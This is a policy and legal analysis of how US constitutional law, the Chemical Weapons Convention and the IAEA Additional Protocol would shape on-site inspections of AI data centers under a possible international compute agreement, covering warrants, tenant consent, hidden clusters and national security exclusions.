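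Yoo got only part of the independent review he wanted, because the judge must issue the warrant if the affidavit is complete. OPCW staff also still conduct the inspections, though with American escorts. Pilon's objection remains, but it challenges 60 years of Supreme Court decisions, so a lower court could not adopt it.

Requiring warrants also meant the government did not have to defend the weakest part of Shiffrin's testimony. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court warned that warrantless inspections may be unlawful if they are so rare that the owner has no real expectation of one. A chemical company could have made that argument, because there would be at most 20 inspections a year among hundreds of plants.

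### The two-hour rule

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must normally give the United States at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. But if its inspectors are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The short notice is meant to stop anyone from clearing out the building while the inspectors are elsewhere on the site.

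Two hours' notice leaves little time to ask for consent and then get a warrant. The act therefore lets the government enter without either, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment", which leaves the constitutional question to the courts. The clause applies to few sites. Many of them are nuclear facilities with federal licences and frequent federal inspections, and these have a good chance of counting as closely regulated. A company that refused entry under this clause would take a greater legal risk than one that refused ordinary access, because the visit might be lawful without consent or a warrant.

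Inspectors at the example campus might want the same power. An inspector counting chips in one hall could then ask to see the next before the operator had time to change anything. Copying the nuclear clause would be risky, since its legality would depend on whether data centers are closely regulated. It would be safer to get consent or a warrant for every relevant hall at the start, so that inspectors could move between them without further permission.

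### Whether data centers are closely regulated

Data centers probably do not qualify as closely regulated today. They must follow building codes, electrical rules and air pollution limits for their backup generators, but so must many other businesses. Operators need no federal licence to run AI chips. In *Patel*, the majority noted that if ordinary licensing and hygiene rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. The environmental laws Shiffrin lists might not convince the Court now that even chemical plants are closely regulated.

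*Donovan v. Dewey* supports a serious argument on the other side. The Court said that the age of the regulations cannot be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. A Congress that had approved a treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe could make formal findings about the danger and require licences and regular inspections. This is what Pilon meant by letting the government regulate its way out of the Fourth Amendment, but the Court has accepted versions of it.

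Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that *Patel* appeared to restrict the exception, so relying on it would be risky. If a compute law had no warrant procedure, the first operator to object could stop inspections nationwide until the case ended.

### A neutral plan for data centers

An administrative warrant seems much more promising, because *Barlow's* does not limit these warrants to particular industries. The agency needs a neutral plan and a legitimate public purpose. Under a simple plan, it would inspect every site above a high threshold once a year and choose extra visits by lottery, weighted by computing capacity and the time since the last visit. Probably between ten and a hundred American sites exceed the threshold BIS proposed in 2024, so visiting them all every year would be feasible. This plan would leave officials almost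 no discretion to target a company.

The plan would stop being neutral if another government could choose the sites. Suppose a Chinese representative could name three American data centers each year without giving a reason. A judge could not tell whether the representative suspected a violation or wanted to look at a competitor. Negotiators could let the international body's lottery select sites for routine visits and handle accusations through a separate procedure with a stricter standard.

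The chemical notice periods would work for counting chips, but not on their own for checking how the operator used them. Emptying a hall of 50,000 chips within 120 hours would mean removing more than 1,200 eight-chip servers a day, which would be hard to hide. But in the same 120 hours, the hall could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough for 21 training runs at the limit in the MIRI draft, and someone could delete the logs in minutes. To check how the chips were used, inspectors would need tamper-evident records from before the notice arrived.

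Administrative warrants are poorly suited to continuous monitoring. The warrants under both acts cover one visit with a start and an expected end, whereas the MIRI draft calls for an ongoing presence. The chemical treaty does allow monitoring instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, but BIS does not anticipate any at the sites it regulates, so there is little existing practice to follow.

A compute law could instead require the operator to run approved meters and file the readings, and use inspections to check that the meters are accurate. Courts have tended to tolerate reporting duties more than searches. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), for example, the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions.

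### Who can consent on a shared campus

A chemical plant usually has one manager who can agree to an inspection, but the example campus has an operator, a developer and many other customers. Both implementing acts allow consent from the "owner, operator, occupant, or agent in charge", and a hurried official might conclude that consent from any one of these parties is enough.

The Supreme Court has been stricter about consent when property is shared. It held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house (*Chapman v. United States*, 1961) and that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room (*Stoner v. California*, 1964). Both cases were criminal and neither involved a business tenant, but the same reasoning applies here. The operator could probably admit inspectors to the common areas, the power equipment and the hall it runs as a public cloud.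 The developer would have to consent for its own halls, even if the operator owned the building and the chips. If the developer refused, a warrant for the whole campus would need to name those halls, and the developer should receive its own notice.

Under the IAEA regime, if inspectors can't get into a location they have asked to see, the Bureau of Industry and Security may seek consent from a neighbour as a partial remedy, according to its *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*. At the campus, the operator could let inspectors examine the electrical supply to the developer's halls from outside, where a fast meter might show whether a large training run was under way.

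The developer could still object. In 2018, a federal appeals court held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* that a city utility searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable. A detector that takes two readings a second would reveal far more, but a business has weaker privacy rights than a household. The law could settle the matter in advance by making the meter part of the operator's reporting duty and requiring the operator to tell its tenants about it.

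### What protects the tenants' data

*Patel* protects the operator's own records. Miller (2015), in *Supreme Court Clarifies 4th Amendment Protection for Business Records*, expected the ruling to matter to businesses in every industry that keep confidential information about customers. A cloud company could rely on *Patel* to demand review before handing over its customer logs. The ruling would not necessarily help the customers, whose interests may differ from the company's.

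For decades, customers had little protection of their own, because the Supreme Court held that people give up their privacy in information they share with a bank or phone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone companies' long-term records of a customer's location. The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, where police investigating a robbery had obtained about two hours of a suspect's location data from Google. The Court held that this was a search even though the suspect had chosen to share the data, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

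Neither case involved a company's computing. A log showing that a customer rented 5,000 chips for a week is an ordinary billing record, and the older rule may still apply to it. Training data and model weights are different, because the customer created or collected them and the operator only stores and processes them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for separate reasons, treated a user's location data as the user's own "papers and effects" even though Google held it. On that view, a developer would have a strong claim to protection for a model kept in a rented data hall. Inspectors would then need a warrant that specifically covers the customer's files, and a warrant to count the operator's chips would not be enough.

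The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 may also restrict what the operator can hand over. Companies that offer storage or computing to the public generally may not disclose the contents of customers' stored communications without the customer's consent or a form of legal process listed in the act. The list includes criminal warrants and, for some data, subpoenas and court orders, but not administrative inspection warrants. It is unclear whether model weights count as communications, and a hall leased to one developer might not be a service to the public.

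The same act treats billing and usage records less strictly. It bars operators from volunteering them to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American federal, state or local agency. A cloud company could therefore arguably show its usage logs to an international inspector but not to the BIS official escorting the inspector. A compute law would have to override this rule explicitly. It could list the records that operators must disclose, such as chip-hours by hall and by numbered account, and leave out names and contents unless a customer's use passed the threshold for training runs. Above that threshold, the customer would have to declare the run anyway, and inspectors could ask the customer directly for consent.

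### The ban on forced waivers

The simplest way to avoid these problems would be to require companies to give up their rights in advance. Stockton's study recommended this for chemical plants in 1992. Government contractors and licensees that handled scheduled chemicals, or whose work involved national security, would have to agree to inspections as a condition of their contracts or licenses. The study relied on *Zap v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that a contractor had given up its privacy in certain business records by agreeing to let the government inspect them.

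The U.S. Code bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for purposes related to the Chemical Weapons Convention, as a condition of a federal contract or "any benefit from the United States". *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors* repeats the rule for federal contractors, but still lets agencies inspect whether a contractor is doing the work it was hired for. The general provisions of the Additional Protocol Implementation Act contain no such ban, perhaps because many nuclear firms already accept inspections under their licences.

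The government would be more tempted to make consent to inspections a condition of contracts and permits for data centers, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to federal agencies, and developers of large sites often want federal permits or land. The existing ban on such conditions covers only the chemical treaty, so unless Congress passed a new one, a president could try to require consent to compute inspections in every such deal. Courts would still expect a reasonable connection between the condition and the benefit. In *Parks v. Watson* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled that a city could not demand a developer's geothermal wells in return for selling the developer unrelated public land. A consent clause would be easiest to defend in a contract for AI computing on the chips that inspectors want to see, and much harder to defend in a contract to host an agency's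 email.

Hyperscalers would probably ask Congress to copy the chemical weapons law's ban on requiring anyone to waive constitutional rights as a condition of a government contract or benefit, and senators who cared about the warrant rules would have reason to agree. But a licence might count as a benefit, and the ban could then stop the government from licensing large clusters on condition that inspectors stay on site. A drafter who wanted continuous monitoring would have to exempt those licences by name.

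## Inspections of undeclared and suspected sites

Routine inspections only reach sites whose owners have filed a declaration. An operator that planned to break a compute agreement would not file, so the lottery could never pick its building. Both treaties have a procedure for reaching such sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state request an inspection of a suspected site in another, and the Additional Protocol lets the IAEA ask to visit a place that the United States never listed. The chemical procedure is much more detailed, but no state has used it.

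### How a challenge inspection works

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that doubts another member's compliance can start by asking that member for an explanation, and the member has 10 days to answer. If the answer is unconvincing, the government that asked can seek more information through the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states that supervises the OPCW's work. When the question concerns an American company covered by the chemical regulations, the company has five working days to answer BIS, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*.

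The accuser can also skip this step and request a challenge inspection. Its request must identify the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, which requires the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

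The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the OPCW to give the accused state at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their landing, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The two sides can negotiate the site's boundary for up to 24 hours at the airport and another 72 at the site. The state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing, and they can then work there for up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. The accusing state may send an observer, but none of its citizens can serve on the inspection team.

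With the minimum warning, up to five days can therefore pass before inspectors enter, the same as the notice for a routine inspection of a Schedule 3 plant. The main difference is that someone watches the exits for most of that time. Watching the exits would work well against an operator that tried to truck servers out of a data center, but inspectors may not search departing employees or their private cars, so an employee could carry out a year of usage logs on a disk in a pocket.

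### The criminal warrant

BIS can host a challenge inspection at any private facility in the United States, whether or not its owner has to file declarations. The owner has four hours to consent. If the owner refuses, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires the government to give the judge:

- the OPCW's information about why the accuser chose the site
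- any other information about whether the choice was reasonable
- the length and scope of the inspection, the areas and records that inspectors want to see, and the samples they want to take
- appropriate evidence or reasons from the accusing state
- any other evidence of probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act or is violating it
- the names of the inspectors and of the US officials who will go with them

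The main difficulty is showing probable cause. The treaty lets a government request an inspection because of a "concern" about "possible non-compliance", but an American judge needs sworn facts that show a fair probability of finding evidence of a violation at that site. A government could therefore make an honest request that satisfies the treaty but fails in court.

Congress also set a higher standard than the Justice Department had thought necessary. In the 1996 testimony, Shiffrin expected an administrative warrant to be enough for a challenge inspection of a declared plant, but the act requires a criminal warrant for every refused challenge inspection. As a result, the government can more easily compel an inspection of a plant that a computer picked at random than of the same plant after a foreign government has accused it of making nerve gas.

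Hersey and Ventura concluded that the Fourth Amendment made challenge inspections impractical, because the Justice Department would probably be unable to meet the standard for a warrant. A scenario from a 2002 workshop suggests that this is too pessimistic. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional accusation against a chemical complex, based on three pieces of evidence. A worker from the complex had told a pediatrician that a plant there made "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted phone call, two managers argued about missing ingredients for a defense ministry order, and one of those ingredients was used to make nerve agents. Infrared images showed unusual activity at night.

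If the complex were in Ohio, a judge would probably not issue a warrant on the doctor's account alone, because the doctor did not know the worker's name. But in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a warrant prompted by an anonymous letter, because police had confirmed many of the letter's details. The phone call and the images could corroborate the doctor's account in the same way, if the government had obtained the recording lawfully. However, few accusers would have evidence this good.

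### What other countries would conclude

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state must allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking into account any constitutional duties it has regarding property rights, searches and seizures. Shiffrin relied on this clause to argue that if the Fourth Amendment blocked a challenge inspection, the United States would "remain in full compliance with its obligations".

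This is only partly right. The same paragraph forbids a state from using the clause to conceal evasion, and the next one requires a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. If a judge refused a warrant and the US government then did nothing, it would breach the treaty.

The United States would also not be the final judge of its own compliance. The inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and their report goes to every member state. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred. Its members would know that the judge had ruled only on the strength of the evidence and that nobody had looked inside. Some would ask why an innocent company had not consented, and how hard US officials had argued for the warrant.

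In February 1993, the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. By April, the agency's board had found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, without having established what was at the sites. A US refusal of access would be easier to defend because it would come from an independent judge applying a rule that the treaty recognises, but suspicion would remain.

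After the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons, Sudan set up a national committee, which found no evidence of their use. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that US Ambassador Nicole Shampaine responded at the OPCW in July 2026 that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms are not a substitute" for independent verification. A federal court is far more independent than Sudan's committee, but a diplomat whose inspectors were kept out of an American building would surely quote her statement.

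The Senate would almost certainly insist on a similar constitutional clause in a compute agreement. China would then have the same right to cite its domestic law, and Americans would have little confidence in a Chinese court's decision to keep inspectors out of a data center. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what a government must provide when a court refuses entry, such as electricity records and interviews with staff.

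### Why nobody has requested one

In the 29 years since the convention took effect, no member has requested a challenge inspection, even after accusing another of violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantánamo Bay. Eight countries, including the United States, had held practice inspections by then, but only with teams of about ten people.

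Syria was probably the best opportunity for a challenge inspection. After a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at the Barzah research center near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice under a special order from the Executive Council and found nothing suspicious. But their first visit came more than five weeks after Syria received notice, and they did not see every area. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that governments confident enough to bomb the site had enough evidence to request a challenge inspection.

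Greengarden identifies several reasons a government might not request an inspection. The accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The accuser must also explain its suspicions, which might expose its intelligence sources. China, Iran and Russia have argued that the treaty requires a government to exhaust all consultations first, while the European Union reads the text as only encouraging them. In Syria's case, the government might have illegally refused entry, which would have shown other governments that they could do the same.

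The OPCW might also struggle to carry out an inspection. In Tucker's scenario, it needed 30 inspectors, but the available flights could carry only about 20 passengers a day, and the cost forced it to cut routine inspections. Its finances are now worse. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

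Governments have been just as cautious over Sudan. The United States imposed sanctions in January 2025 without publishing its evidence, as Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* noted, and Sudan complained that the United States had bypassed the OPCW. That June, the Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW, in a *Note Verbale* (2025), asked the Executive Council to help clarify the situation. In October, Human Rights Watch called for a challenge inspection, MyJoyOnline reported. In September 2026 the OPCW told The National (2026) that the clarification process was continuing and that it would do more if a member formally asked. No member has, although Sudan has lost some diplomatic support. In November it failed to keep its seat on the Executive Council for the term starting in May 2027, according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on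 Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026).

These reasons would apply even more strongly to a compute agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have many sensitive sites that the other could ask to inspect in return, and each would worry that an accusation would end the agreement.

### Undeclared locations under the Additional Protocol

The nuclear regime avoids some of this because the IAEA makes the request, so no government has to accuse another in public. The agency can ask to visit a location missing from the US declaration. It normally raises a question first, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary access* rules then give the company 15 days to answer through BIS. The IAEA can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

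Inspectors can visit undeclared locations only "as agreed to by the U.S. Government", which weakens the precedent. The United States could obtain that condition because its participation is voluntary. China would be unlikely to accept the condition in a compute agreement unless it got the same right, and inspections of undeclared sites would then depend on the consent of the government under suspicion.

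The warrant rules for nuclear sites are more useful for drafting compute rules. Under the U.S. Code, a warrant can be based on either a neutral inspection plan or specific evidence that a report is wrong or incomplete. The second ground fits a hidden data center well, because the violation would be a missing declaration.

Specific evidence for an inspection may also be easier to supply than probable cause for a criminal warrant. In *Marshall v. Horn Seed Co.* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a workplace safety inspection prompted by a complaint required some plausible basis for expecting a violation, a lower standard than for a criminal warrant. No court appears to have applied that standard to the Additional Protocol. Judges expect a criminal warrant when officials mainly want evidence for a prosecution, so a compute law would need to keep treaty inspections separate from criminal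 investigations.

### Evidence of a hidden data center

Suppose a foreign government suspects that a former factory in Ohio contains 13,000 undeclared H100s, about enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. At the example campus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the building would draw about 20 megawatts.

The utility's records would show the power use, and US officials could probably get them with a subpoena. But a steelworks or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw 20 megawatts. A detector that recognises the pattern of power use during training would narrow the possibilities, but it could still produce many false alarms. If officials used a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate on 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which had a hidden training run, they would get about ten false alarms along with the real one. Without other evidence, each alarm would have only about a 1 in 11 chance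 of being right.

Satellite images could reveal new cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators. The Supreme Court held in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) that the government did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft. It suggested that the government might need one to use satellite technology unavailable to the public, but companies now sell detailed satellite images to anyone. The images would support the power records but would not show what was inside the building.

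Chip shipments are better evidence of an offense. If a distributor's records show that 13,000 chips went to a buyer that never declared them, someone has probably broken the law. But the buyer may have moved or resold the chips, and a judge must have reason to believe they are in the particular building to be inspected. Sales records therefore work well alongside data on power use, which can indicate where the missing chips might be.

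A technician who had worked in the building could supply both facts. Judges give more weight to a named witness with first-hand knowledge than to an anonymous caller, whose story officials would have to check. With a credible insider, delivery records and a matching power bill, the government would very likely get a criminal warrant. Satellite images and a power bill alone would probably not be enough for one, but they might support an administrative warrant under a rule like the one for nuclear sites.

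Smaller clusters would be much harder to find. A cluster of 130 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days while drawing only about 200 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Outside measurements would help little, and the case for an inspection would depend on sales records or an insider.

### Showing foreign intelligence to a judge

Some of the best evidence might come from a foreign intelligence service. A US judge could consider it, because warrant applications may include second-hand information and the company does not normally attend the hearing. Federal judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already review secret evidence when the government applies to monitor suspected foreign agents.

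The judge would still need a reason to believe the information, and a rival government's word would not be enough. Under the chemical rules, a challenge request goes to the Executive Council, and the US government must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" from the accuser in its notice to the company. Officials could argue that a secret source is not "appropriate" to disclose, but an accuser with an informant inside the building might not want to risk exposing them.

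It would be safer for US officials to treat the foreign information as a lead. They could check sales and power records, talk to former employees and apply for a warrant based on their own findings. This would take weeks, whereas the chemical timetable allows only about five days. A compute agreement could give the accused government perhaps 30 days to investigate a confidential tip before the accuser could make a formal request. The accuser would have to trust US officials to investigate an American company properly, so the agreement should also require those officials to report what they had checked.

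### If the owner and the judge both refuse

When inspectors cannot enter a suspected nuclear site, they can sometimes find evidence at a neighbouring site instead, because traces of nuclear material may escape into the surrounding area. Chips leave no such traces, so inspectors could learn little from visiting most of a hidden data center's neighbours. The exception is the electric utility, which could let inspectors install a fast power meter at its substation if the law authorised it.

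The chemical treaty also lets inspectors take air and soil samples and use instruments in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. With similar rights at a data center, they could estimate the building's power use from the heat its cooling equipment gives off, without relying on the utility's records. In the United States, they would need permission from whoever owned the surrounding land.

Partial entry would be more informative. British officials who ran practice challenge inspections at government sites concluded that "no building is so sensitive" that inspectors cannot have some access, according to Tucker. An owner who refused a full inspection might agree to let one inspector look into the hall from the doorway. Seeing rows of high-powered servers would show that the building was not a warehouse and could give a judge the missing evidence for a warrant, though it would not establish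 what the servers were computing.

A compute law could also reduce the need for accusations by including undeclared buildings in its neutral inspection plan. The agency could ask utilities for a list of customers that draw more than 10 megawatts, ask each customer what the electricity is for, and choose some by lottery for a short visit. The agency might then be able to get an administrative warrant without any evidence against the owner. Courts would probably be more skeptical of this plan than of one limited to declared data centers, because most of the buildings would have nothing to do with AI. The plan would be easier to defend if visits lasted an hour and inspectors checked only for AI chips.

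## Excluding national security sites

The government sometimes wants to keep inspectors out. If a building held an intelligence agency's computers, for example, officials would not admit foreign inspectors even if the owner consented and a judge would sign a warrant. The text of the US Additional Protocol includes a national security exclusion, which the IAEA accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general exclusion, but Congress gave the President the power to refuse inspections.

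Excluding national security sites from nuclear inspections does little harm because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep nuclear weapons, so work inside an American weapons laboratory is not the diversion to weapons that the IAEA looks for in other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits all its members from having chemical weapons, so a building closed to inspectors could contain exactly what the treaty bans. A compute agreement would have the same problem if it limited training by governments as well as companies.

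### The exclusion in the Additional Protocol

Article 1.b, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes in its guidance, requires the United States to apply the whole protocol except where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to locations or information associated with them. Article 1.c also lets the United States use managed access for the same activities, so officials can show inspectors part of a site instead of closing all of it. Countries without nuclear weapons sign the model text, which has no such exclusion.

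The article does not define "direct national security significance". The word "direct" presumably means that a factory cannot be excluded just because it sells some valves to the Navy, but the United States makes that judgment itself. The IAEA could accept this because American participation was voluntary and because keeping inspectors out of a weapons laboratory gives no American company an advantage over its foreign competitors.

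Congress wrote detailed rules for the exclusion into the Additional Protocol Implementation Act. The act forbids the government to declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or to let the IAEA inspect one. Officials also may not give the IAEA information of direct national security significance about any facility "associated with activities" of the two departments, which could include a contractor's building. The act does not permit anyone to give the IAEA classified information.

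The government must also review each site before declaring it. At least 60 days before sending the first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the President had to give Congress a list of the sites and the reasons for including each one. The President also had to certify that every agency with a national security interest in a site had examined it, and that measures were in place to protect secrets during an inspection. The same procedure applies to adding or removing a site. At least every five years, the President must reassess the sites open to inspection for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit.

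Congress was strictest about environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil or water and look for traces of nuclear work, because a sample can reveal activities they were not meant to see. The United States may allow sampling only if the President determines that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance, and that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in countries without nuclear weapons. "Setting a good example of cooperation" does not count as necessary. That exclusion is odd, because Congress wrote in its findings in the U.S. Code that the United States joined partly to encourage other countries to do the same.

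A review by the security agencies would suit a compute law, since probably no more than a hundred American data centers are above the high threshold that BIS proposed in 2024. But the nuclear timetable would be too slow. If operators had to update the register every 90 days, as in the MIRI draft, a 60-day wait in Congress would take up most of each cycle for a new site. With reviews only every five years, a cloud operator could sign a government customer, move it in and replace all the chips before the next review. Reviewing a hall whenever the government starts or stops using it would be better.

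The closest equivalent of an environmental sample at a data center is a reading from a fast power meter outside the hall. Security agencies would probably ask for a presidential veto over meters too. The IAEA can manage without sampling in the United States because it is not trying to find out whether the country has a weapons programme, but inspectors checking a limit on training would have much less evidence without the meters.

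### The President's power to refuse chemical inspections

"Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", Section 307 of the CWC Implementation Act lets the President refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the ...", according to the U.S. Code.

Section 307 is much broader than the protocol's nuclear exclusion, which covers cases where access would reach activities of direct security significance. Section 307 covers any inspection that might threaten a national security interest, whether the plant is private or government-owned and whether the inspection is routine or a challenge inspection. It does not require the President to explain a refusal to the OPCW or to offer another way of settling the question.

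Congress had to put this power to refuse inspections in domestic law because Article XXII of the convention bans reservations (Arms Control Association, 1997), statements that let a country join a treaty but opt out of parts of it. The ban on refusing inspections had been an American idea. In 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a US draft in Geneva that provided for challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal.

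The sharpest criticism came from two senators who nonetheless supported the bills containing the provision. They spoke in May 1998 on an earlier bill with almost the same wording (Congressional Record, 1998). Joseph Biden, a Democrat, said that refusing a properly authorised inspection would nearly always violate the convention, and he expected China, Iran and other countries to seize on the precedent even if no president ever used the power. Pete Domenici, a Republican, compared the provision to Saddam Hussein's refusal to let UN inspectors into Iraq's presidential palaces. The White House had called the provision harmless because the administration did not intend to use it. Domenici answered that in that case it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

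Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher in Washington, made the fullest case against the provision. Smithson wrote in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that some officials defended it as boilerplate that would protect the country from frivolous requests, but that the treaty already had ways to deter and punish such requests. The people with secrets to protect had not asked for the provision either. A year earlier, Smithson had written in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules.

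Section 307 probably does not breach the convention merely by existing, because it allows the President to refuse an inspection but does not require it. A president could also read its opening words as a limit, and refuse only where this would not harm the treaty's aim. But using it to refuse a properly authorised inspection would usually be a breach, and under international law a country cannot use its own statutes to excuse a breach. Woolf, in *Arms Control in the 106th Congress* (1999), reported that the treaty's supporters similarly argued that the provision could put the United States in violation. Many of them hoped the next Congress would change it, but Congress did not, and the section is still in the code.

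The main defense of section 307 is that it was one of the concessions needed for the treaty. Tucker wrote in 2001 that the Clinton administration had accepted the exemptions in the US legislation as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. The Senate approved the convention with only seven votes more than it needed. Biden accepted the later bill despite its flaws because the administration thought passing it mattered more than taking time to correct it.

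No one can know whether the treaty would have failed without this concession. But the argument for it was stronger in 1997 and 1998 than it is now, when repeal would not put US membership at risk. Tucker suggested that the president promise not to use the power while in office, a smaller step than repeal that did not need Congress. The United States could then have requested a challenge inspection elsewhere without giving the other country an easy excuse to refuse.

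No president appears to have used section 307. The most likely occasion would be a challenge inspection, and no government has ever requested one, although the OPCW (2025) was still reporting to its members on its readiness to conduct one. Refusing a routine inspection would have been hard to keep quiet, because the OPCW's inspectors and the other members would have known.

### Whether other countries copied it

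India provides the best evidence that other countries copied the American exemptions. Section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) lets the government deny an inspection it considers contrary to the country's national security or economic interests. Parliament passed the act less than two years after the US act. Another part of it bars inspectors from sending samples to a foreign laboratory, as the American law does. The Indian act does not mention the United States, but two matching exemptions so soon after the US act are unlikely to be a coincidence.

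India's version is narrower than section 307 because it applies only to inspections of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", the convention's term for plants that were built or used to make weapons. A government that relied on it to keep inspectors out of an undeclared factory would come close to admitting that the factory was for making weapons. India's version is also broader because it allows "economic interests" as a ground, which the American law does not, and that phrase could cover almost any commercial secret.

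Tucker reported that Russia had also taken steps to copy the exemptions, but it is unclear whether Russia ever enacted one. Smithson found other kinds of imitation. When inspectors wanted to put tamperproof tags on chemical munitions stored in the US, American officials tried to limit the tags to two per bunker. Russia and South Korea later gave the same reasons, almost word for word, for limiting tagging at their own sites. Two countries told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the American ban on sending samples abroad.

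These examples support Biden's and Domenici's prediction that other countries would follow the American lead, but they do not show that the right of refusal has let anyone hide chemical weapons. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so no government has had to refuse one. The harm may be mostly indirect, in that a known right of refusal gives members one more reason not to request an inspection. Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007), described challenge inspections as one of four safety nets for chemicals and plants that the declaration system misses, and thought that members had not used any of the four effectively.

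### Government work in commercial data centers

Few chemical plants do secret government work alongside commercial production, but this mixture is common at data centers and takes several forms. Most ordinary agency work, such as email and public websites, can run on machines that also serve other customers, with software keeping each customer's work separate. Cloud companies run more sensitive work in separate government regions, which are groups of data centers with their own networks and restrictions on which staff may run them. Amazon opened its first in 2011. Secret and top secret work runs in other regions that have no connection to the public internet.

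The military buys much of its computing from the same companies that would have to file declarations. In 2022, the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion for work at every classification level. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts. At the example campus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for roughly 870,000 chips.

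AI developers have also moved toward military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Anthropic released models built for classified work. These contracts are small compared with the cost of the largest data centers, but they make it harder to separate commercial from military AI. A developer might train one general model, sell it to the public and adapt it for an intelligence agency. If the agreement excluded "activities" of national security significance, the developer's lawyers could argue that the original training run was one of them.

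In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites for private data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, both of which do nuclear weapons work. If a compute law copied the 2006 act's ban on declaring Energy Department sites of direct national security significance, a commercial AI campus inside one of those reservations might be left off the register. That would depend on whether officials treated the campus or the whole reservation as the site. Because the ban extends to "former" sites, the same question could come up at an old weapons plant where no secret work remains. If such campuses were exempt, companies that disliked inspections would have a reason to build on these sites.

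*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping AI data centers off military installations. It rates the rule as highly feasible and expects it to take one to two years. That may be realistic for new buildings, but applying the rule to existing government cloud regions would mean moving secret networks that took years to build and approve, and the agencies would resist.

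### What happens if one hall is excluded

One of the four halls on the example campus is a government hall. If the agreement excluded it, inspectors would count 150,000 chips and leave 50,000 uncounted. At full speed, the uncounted chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a 30-day month. That is enough for 130 training runs prohibited under the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations, or 65 if the chips ran at half speed.

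A higher limit would not solve the problem, because the operator would not have to account for the excluded hall. A run of 10^26 operations there would take 23 days at full speed and leave no gap in the operator's accounts.

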